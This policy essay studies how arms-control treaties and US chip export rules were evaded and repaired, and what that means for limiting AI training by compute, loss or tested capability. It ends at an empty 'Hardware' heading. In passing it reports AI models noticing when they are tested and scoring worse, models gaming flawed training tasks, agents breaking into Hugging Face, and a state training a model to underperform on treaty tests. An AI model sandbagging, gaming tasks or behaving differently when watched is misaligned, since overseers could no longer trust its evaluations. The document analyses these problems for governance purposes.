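Governments have often had to rewrite a limit because the first version allowed something they had meant to stop, or because they could not tell whether anyone had broken it. This happened with four arms-control treaties and an American rule on chip exports. The repairs took between seven months and sixteen years, and some still gave the party that made them necessary much of what it wanted.

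### Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. The treaty, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. It defined a carrier as a warship displacing more than 10,000 tons and "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". A 9,000-ton ship that only carried aircraft was therefore not a carrier under the treaty, and a country could build any number of them.

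The drafters probably had another reason for mentioning 10,000 tons. Article XI banned all warships above that size except carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), so the treaty had to establish which large ships were carriers. Small carriers did not matter for that ban, but they mattered a good deal for the tonnage cap, which relied on the same definition.

By the late 1920s two large carriers had taken up about two-thirds of Japan's allowance. In November 1929 a Mitsubishi yard in Yokohama began work on a much smaller carrier, the Ryujo, planned at about 8,000 tons with room for 24 aircraft. The navy then decided that 24 were too few to be useful. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the navy doubled the number by adding a second hangar without enlarging the ship.

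Japan hardly needed a legal argument, because the parties had agreed to use the treaty's listed definitions, and nobody could appeal to what sailors meant by an aircraft carrier. US President Herbert Hoover did not accuse anyone of a breach. He told reporters that there had been "either an intentional or unintentional lapse" in the treaty, and that some countries had designed small carriers or meant to build them (*The President's News Conference*, 1930).

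Four days later the five powers signed a new treaty in London. Article 3 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps, extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Ryujo, still on the slipway, now took up about a tenth of Japan's carrier tonnage allowance, and Japan built no more ships like it.

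Repairing the text took eight years and required a five-power conference. Japan had designed the Ryujo to stay within the exemption's tonnage limit, which left the ship so top-heavy that it went back to the shipyard within a year of entering service. After a second refit in 1936, it displaced about 10,400 tons, too much to qualify for the exemption.

The London treaty also created new exemptions. Article 8 exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan designed torpedo boats to fit, with more weapons than such small hulls could safely carry. One capsized in a storm in March 1934, and most of its crew died. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no guns above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches and a design speed of at most 20 knots. A navy could still build any number of these ships, but they would be little use in a battle. An exemption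 for small training runs could likewise set conditions on what a run produces as well as limit its size.

The new definition kept the word "exclusive", and article 3 expressly allowed a cruiser with a flight deck to still be classed as a cruiser. A further treaty in 1936 covered ships "designed or adapted primarily" for carrying and operating aircraft, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. But Japan had walked out of the negotiations by then and never signed it.

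### The missile that was not heavy

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the interim agreement known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. Article II also forbade converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy missiles, but the agreement did not define "heavy". The Americans were worried about the SS-9, which the narrative published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as the largest and most powerful Soviet missile at the time.

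The Soviet delegation refused an American request to define a heavy missile, so on the last day of the talks the Americans read out their own definition. They would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. *SALT I Interim Agreement*, the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, includes this definition among the unilateral statements. The Americans had dealt with mobile missiles in much the same way six days earlier, when they withdrew a proposed ban and announced that they would regard deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

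The two sides did agree that neither would significantly increase the dimensions of its missile silos, and that "significantly" meant by more than 10 to 15 percent. But the wording did not settle whether a party could increase both diameter and depth by that much. Because a silo is roughly a cylinder, widening it by 15 percent would increase its volume by about 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Also making it 15 percent deeper would bring the increase to about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

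The Soviet Union soon began to replace the SS-11, a light missile, with the SS-19, which could lift several times as much and carried up to six warheads that it could aim at separate targets. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions.

The Soviet legal position was strong because a statement that the other side has rejected does not become part of a treaty. Soviet negotiators had maintained throughout the talks that the agreement did not need a definition, and they had made clear that they did not accept the American one. The State Department conceded in a 1979 report, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that the SS-19's size was "not a violation" and that the Americans had raised it to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles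 mattered to them.

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* was more critical of the agreement. It connected the ambiguities in SALT I to Soviet systems then under development, and warned that legalistic defences could be self-defeating if they ignored the political context. Development of the Soviet SS-19 missile was certainly well advanced by 1972. When a negotiating partner refuses to define a term on which a limit depends, it may well have a project that the definition would restrict, and the other side should find out before signing.

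The parties repaired the text in SALT II, signed in June 1979. Article II classed a missile as heavy if either its launch-weight or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile deployed by either side on the date of signature (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979). Launch-weight was the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight was the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that aimed and released them, and the decoys and other aids for getting through defences. Because exceeding either threshold was enough, an engineer could not avoid the heavy classification by making a missile lighter overall while increasing what it could deliver.

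The drafters also replaced the percentage limit on silo dimensions with a 32 percent limit on the increase in internal volume, and let each side choose how to divide the increase between width and depth. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone would produce the same increase in volume, so the figure seems to have come from the stricter reading of the old rule. They measured the increase from the silo's "original" volume, which they defined as its volume on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later. Without a fixed starting point, a party could have enlarged a silo by 30 percent and then claimed the right to another 30 percent. A state that resumes training from a saved model and restarts the count at zero is doing something similar.

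The heaviest light missile on the date of signature was the SS-19, so the repair made the missile that had caused the trouble the upper limit for light missiles. This happened because the parties defined the term seven years late, when the Soviet Union had already deployed the SS-19 and was not going to scrap it to satisfy a definition. If the parties to a training treaty leave "training run" undefined until one of them has trained a much larger model, they may end up defining the term around that model.

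Numerical definitions also required better intelligence. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical article in the CIA's files, says American analysts needed more than two years to determine the SS-19's characteristics with confidence. SALT II restricted changes in missile size to 5 percent, but the Americans reportedly knew the volumes of existing Soviet missiles only to within about 10 percent. The United States never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Presidents Carter and Reagan nonetheless agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

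### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 is the closest of the five to a cap on training runs, because it set a numerical limit on each test. It barred both superpowers from underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was clear, but nobody could predict or measure a yield exactly.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet side pointed out during the negotiations that a weapon with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might exceed the limit by accident. In an understanding that FAS reproduces, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but they did not define "slight". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

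In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. American seismologists then tried to work out from earthquake stations abroad whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. They used a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀Y

where m is the magnitude of the seismic waves, Y the yield in kilotons, b a number of about 0.75 and a a constant that depends on the rock. The Americans knew the constant for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock beneath the surface absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits the waves better, so an explosion there produces a larger signal. Suppose an analyst sets a too low by 0.3. The estimated yield is then too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 375.

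In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union replied that it had kept to the limit and that the Americans had misjudged the geology. Many seismologists outside the government agreed, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, found the record consistent with Soviet observance of the limit. By then the CIA had revised its method, which lowered its estimates of the tests' yields.

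The parties had foreseen part of this problem too. A protocol to the 1974 treaty required them to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's rock. They were to hand over the data when they exchanged instruments of ratification. The United States would not ratify while it doubted that it could verify the limit, so it did not get the data that would have reduced that doubt. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the parties to start exchanging calibration data at signature.

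The repair required measuring explosions on site. In August and September 1988 each country let specialists from the other measure an explosion at its test site. The Americans favoured a method in which a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. Specialists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

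A new protocol followed in June 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, it provided for measurements of this kind, known as hydrodynamic, as well as seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. A party could measure the other's tests if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors to take rock samples if it was above 35. Both thresholds were far below the limit, so a government could not avoid the inspectors by declaring a planned yield of 149 kilotons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly begins monitoring training at a hundredth of its cap.

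The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and FAS records that it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so despite sixteen years of argument and extensive drilling, American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the protocol.

Even with a cable beside the bomb, the error was around 30 percent, so nobody could have distinguished a yield of 155 kilotons from one of 150. But the measurements could show whether a test was twice the permitted size, which was what the Americans had accused the Soviet Union of hiding. Compute is easier to measure than a nuclear explosion for the developer who owns the chips, but a foreign government would have to estimate it indirectly from satellite pictures and electricity bills, much as the seismologists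 did with yields.

### Army divisions in the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in Paris in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks there, and the Soviet Union's share was 13,150. Article III required the parties to count all such equipment in the area, apart from a short list of exceptions, such as items in museums or awaiting export.

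When the signatories exchanged figures, Western governments found that the Soviet Union had left out some of its forces. It had transferred three motor-rifle divisions (army infantry in armoured vehicles) to the navy for coastal defence, though the soldiers and tanks mostly stayed where they were. It claimed that the treaty did not cover these divisions' equipment or that of its existing naval infantry.

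The Soviet Union based its argument on the January 1989 mandate for the talks, in which the two alliances had agreed to exclude naval forces. Soviet officials reasoned that because the divisions now belonged to the navy, the negotiators had never had authority to limit them. The other 21 signatories all rejected this. The treaty required them to count equipment by type and location, and its exceptions did not include tanks that belonged to the navy. The law of treaties also supported their position, since an interpreter uses the background to negotiations only to supplement the text.

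Being right about the text did not remove the tanks, but it helped that the treaty had not yet entered into force. The Bush administration held off asking the Senate to approve it, the other NATO governments were unwilling to go ahead without the United States, and the Soviet Union wanted the limits it would place on German and other Western forces.

On 14 June 1991 the signatories met in Vienna to record a settlement. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet government promised to limit the equipment of its coastal defence forces and naval infantry to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, and to cut its other forces by the same numbers. The other signatories accepted this in statements of their own. The Soviet navy kept its tanks and the Soviet government did not have to admit that it had misread the treaty, but the total was the same as if the disputed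 equipment had counted all along. The Senate approved the treaty in November.

The dispute took seven months to resolve and left the parties with less trust in each other. A related complaint led to a weaker remedy. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Because the treaty clearly did not forbid this, other states had less bargaining power and obtained only a political pledge from the Soviet government to destroy or convert about 14,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns there by the end of 1995.

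SALT II contains a neater answer to relabelling. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as refuelling tankers, while other aircraft of the same type counted as heavy bombers. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet Union was to give the tankers "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed they could not do a bomber's work and that the other side could check by satellite. The same principle could apply to a data centre that a government says serves existing models only. The government would have to show that the site has a physical feature that makes it unsuitable for large training runs and that the other parties can see.

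### Chips built for the Chinese market

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This was a unilateral rule aimed at companies. NVIDIA, the main seller, had to comply only with the rule's text, whereas parties to a treaty also have a duty to give effect to the treaty's purpose.

The rule required a licence for any chip that met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The department included the second test because a large training run needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, whereas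 a gaming card may be fast but usually works alone.

Within about a month NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections reduced to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. The H800, a similar version of the faster H100, followed in 2023. NVIDIA said, correctly, that the A800 met the government's clear test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Slower connections hinder large training runs, but good engineers can work around much of the loss. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

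The department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and kept only the first measure, which it called total processing performance. A chip that reached 4,800 now needed a licence however slowly it communicated, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

This alone would have left another way around the rule. The H100 scores about 15,800, so four chips with a quarter of its circuitry each would score about 3,950, under the limit, and a buyer could put them back together. The department therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19, and each quarter would have the same density because cutting up a chip reduces its performance and area in the same proportion. The new rule covered any chip with a density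 of 5.92 or more if its total performance was at least 1,600, and set lower limits for chips in between.

NVIDIA also designed a chip to fall below the new thresholds. A data-centre chip could avoid the licence requirement if its total performance was below 2,400 and its density below 3.2. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China, came in at 2,368 and about 2.9. It was much slower than the H100 at training but had faster memory, which matters a great deal for generating text. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so the H20's score understated its usefulness for developing models. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence too, this time citing memory and connection speeds. NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments, but the government relented that summer.

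The 2023 repair removed the test of connection speed, and as a side effect the rule covered NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. NVIDIA then produced a slightly slower version for China to get below 4,800. The American government could at least act quickly. It made its first repair in a year, without needing consent from China or NVIDIA. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new one the next day. A party to a treaty can make that threat only if the treaty gives somebody the power to change its numbers.

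By 2026 the policy had changed direction. In January the Commerce Department announced that it would consider licences for China case by case if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 fits within both limits, but its newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not. The department also set a ceiling on the volume of sales to China, tied to sales in the United States. This ceiling limits a buyer's ability to make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, which none of the earlier versions addressed.

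### Types of gap

Exemptions and thresholds overlap. The Ryujo used an exemption, but its designers were also working to a threshold, as NVIDIA's were. The two need different repairs. An exemption can be closed for good by extending the definition to ships of every size, but moving a threshold gives designers a new one to work to. NVIDIA's H20 followed the A800 within about a year.

The speed of a repair seems to have depended mainly on whether the party seeking it could withhold something. NATO governments had not yet ratified the treaty on conventional forces, and the Commerce Department could stop NVIDIA's sales, so both got a new text quickly. The Americans had little comparable leverage over the SS-19 once SALT I was in force. In all these cases, somebody noticed the gap and cared enough to close it, so they are a poor guide to how many gaps survive. They still give a drafter specific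 things to look for in a treaty on training runs.

| Type of gap | Earlier case | Repair | Time taken | Possible form in a training treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt category | Carriers under 10,000 tons | Definition covering ships of any size | 8 years | Many related runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored |
| Undefined term | "Heavy" missile | Definition by launch-weight and throw-weight | 7 years | "Training" with no rule on whether generating practice attempts counts |
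| Measurement error | 150-kiloton limit on tests | Measurement and inspection on site | 16 years | A foreign estimate of compute too rough to show whether a run crossed the cap |
| Relabelling | Army divisions moved to the navy | Equal cuts in other forces | 7 months | A training run that a government records as testing or as ordinary use of a model |
| Design to the threshold | A800 and H800 chips | Total performance and performance density | 1 year | Clusters of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the same draft allows outside monitored sites |

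## Choosing the quantity to limit

The American export rule of 2022 failed partly because it used connection speed as a criterion, and NVIDIA could lower that speed without making its chips much less useful. Drafters of a training treaty could limit training compute, pre-training loss, tested capability, or hardware. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a lower loss means a better model. Tested capability is how well the model performs on a set of tasks. Hardware is the number of AI chips a party owns or keeps in one place.

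Governments care most about what a model can do, and would probably limit that directly if anyone could measure it before the model existed. Since nobody can, they have to choose another quantity to limit, weighing how closely it tracks the danger against how much early warning it provides and how easy it is to check.

| Quantity | When the figure is available | Who can check it | Relation to danger | How a party could meet the number and miss the aim |
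|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before the run, as a count during and after it | The developer exactly, other states roughly | Loose, and looser as algorithms improve | Get more capability from the same compute |
| Pre-training loss | As a forecast before the run, as a measurement during it | Anyone with the model and an agreed test text | Fairly close for pre-training, absent for reinforcement learning | Make the score worse without weakening the model, or rely on reinforcement learning |
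| Tested capability | After training, or at saved points during it | Evaluators with full access to the model | Closest | Present a model that underperforms on the tests |
| Hardware | Before training | Other states, from sites and sales records | Weakest | Run the permitted chips for longer |

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.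 His proposal was for companies, but governments could limit the same quantity in a treaty.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. A tester takes a text that the model did not see in training, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

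L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. If it is calculated with natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token. On that assumption, Pachocki's figures convert as follows.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
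| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki argues for the measure because it has lasted. Developers have tracked it for years, while one set of benchmarks after another became too easy. It also applies whether people or AI systems do the research, which matters to Pachocki because AI could produce a rush of improvements in pre-training as early as 2027. However, the figures do not establish that lower loss caused the new abilities, and nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

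Pachocki listed four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances outside pre-training, most obviously chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. And nobody knows how low the score can go, since some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability, so a treaty that lowered its limit in equal steps would permit larger and larger gains.

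The comparison problem would be serious between governments. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which it would be unlikely to give to a Chinese inspector. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, according to the announcement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

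The tokenizer alone can change a score substantially. Suppose a tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and a model scores 0.80 nats per token, for a total of 200 nats. If another tokenizer splits the file into 200 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total but scores 1.00 nats per token. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by bytes instead removes the discrepancy, since both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte, but the parties must still agree on a text.

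### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures.

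| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty cap needs a quantity that gives an upper bound on capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give only a lower bound. OpenAI used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason, and a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss does seem to track ability among models with less reinforcement learning, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points.

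OpenAI's own loss curve supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz noticed that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have interfered with little of the company's progress in that time except GPT-4.5. Since then, loss has also failed to track capability in the other direction. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capability.

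The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can manipulate the score. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarised the argument, changes to training could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. Under a loss limit, developers would want a bad score, which is much easier to get than the good test scores they usually work towards.

The third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. A model trained on a badly designed task can learn to maximise its score instead of doing the work. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, models with larger pre-trained bases also showed less misaligned behaviour. The scores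 (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This trend is only weak support for preferring large models with less reinforcement learning, because it covers four models from one company and Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing tests.

Kaplan would still have developers publish loss, but alongside other measures. They would report a capability index for the finished model, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan also linked these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally to develop stronger AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding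 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that companies publish the share of their research that AI performs and how they allocate their compute.

Pachocki and Kaplan both discussed promises by companies that would open their records to outsiders. Two rival governments would trust each other much less, and it is hard to imagine either accepting the other's account of how much AI contributes to its secret research.

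### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Also on 4 December, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI. Kaplan's article repeated McCandlish's statement, and IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* also reported it. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) added that McCandlish had confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

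The statement covers most but not all of the models, and Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, read the wording as consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that anyone can build the strongest model of late 2026 with less than 10^26.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so they would not treat a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model, even if it was among the best in the world when Anthropic released it. McCandlish said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 alone. A treaty that set a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in January 2026, intended to freeze AI at about that level, would have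 permitted most of Anthropic's releases for the rest of the year.

A threshold of 10^25 would cover any model between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic has recommended it for American regulation since June, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 4 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24, so outsiders cannot tell how many Claude models even the lower threshold would miss.

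David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to the lower figure, 10^25 FLOPs, four days before the disclosure. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that people associate with leading models, and warned that compliance costs would favour large laboratories. The disclosure weakens his comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the compute of the threshold he opposed. It does not resolve his objection about cost, which would be stronger against a treaty ceiling that stopped developers outright.

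The commenter backslashN thought the news was bad for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would publish algorithmic improvements, assuming that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers supposed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and another commenter inferred that a pause could not last as long. Nesov thought the length of a pause would depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this year's better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, but the method is right. A drafter should base the cap on the compute that a dangerous model would need with current algorithms rather than on how much the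 largest companies use.

### The case for compute

Kaplan and McCandlish both still regard compute as fundamental to AI development. For a treaty, its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before a run begins:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s the rated speed of each, u the fraction of that speed they achieve and t the running time. A plan to run 10,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed for ten months comes to about 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty body could reject it before the run began. A developer can also forecast loss, but the other parties would have to trust the developer's knowledge of its own methods.

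The same run would leave physical traces. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts, and somebody has to buy the chips, house them and connect the power. A foreign government that knows how many chips a site contains can calculate an upper bound on the compute they could have performed in a given time, though not on capability. Satellites cannot detect loss or test scores, which exist only as files on the developer's machines.

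*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute appealed to regulators. Scaling up pre-training takes huge quantities of scarce resources that governments can track, and "scaling laws" relate those resources to results, so regulators could predict roughly what a run would produce. The paper ties these benefits to the years when pre-training drove progress. Reinforcement learning has made results harder to predict, but governments can still track the resources because it runs on the same chips.

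Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better guide than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. That is a good reason for outsiders to monitor loss, but a less persuasive one for making loss the legal limit. A developer could evade a loss cap by deliberately worsening its model's measured loss, whereas making progress under a compute cap requires finding more efficient methods.

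A cap on each run also doesn't limit research. A company could use a huge amount of compute on small experiments, each far below the cap, and apply the results to make its permitted runs more powerful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies try to relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but they prefer to exempt some safety work and external access. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. A narrower version may reach California's legislature. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the governor's recommendations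 would let the state cap the compute a company uses to have AIs do AI research.

A total budget closes the gap left by small experiments, but it requires someone to sort computation by purpose. A regulator with staff inside a company might manage that, but a foreign inspector would find it much harder than adding up chips and hours. For an agreement between governments, the only workable budget is probably the cruder one that covers all computation at a declared site.

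### Tested capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments fear, and they capture gains from both reinforcement learning and efficient algorithms. But evaluators who test only a finished model will find a forbidden capability after it already exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators could test saved copies of the model during training, but only if they were already inside the company.

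A capability limit also needs an exact score, and the best available scores are approximate. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a treaty set its limit at 155, the model's owner could cite the score to argue that the model complied, while critics could cite the range to argue that it might not. Anthropic adapted Epoch's index to use mostly internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Rival governments using different tests would also get different scores for the same model.

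Failing a hard test used to be decent evidence that a model was not dangerous, but there are fewer and fewer tests that current models fail, as the title of *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported the same difficulty for AI research skills.

Models also notice when someone is testing them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI found that this ability grows with each generation. In a study of six models, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether a model respects warnings with similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. When a model correctly guessed what the test measured, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, but when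 it thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The study measured behaviour rather than maximum ability, and the tests only approximately matched the real cases. Still, a score that varies this much with what a model thinks is being tested is a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty. A state might also train a model to do badly on the treaty's tests, and evaluators would struggle to distinguish that from real weakness.

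Secrecy also makes checking harder. When METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). A government protecting a military model would have stronger reasons for secrecy, and the other parties would have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

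### Hardware

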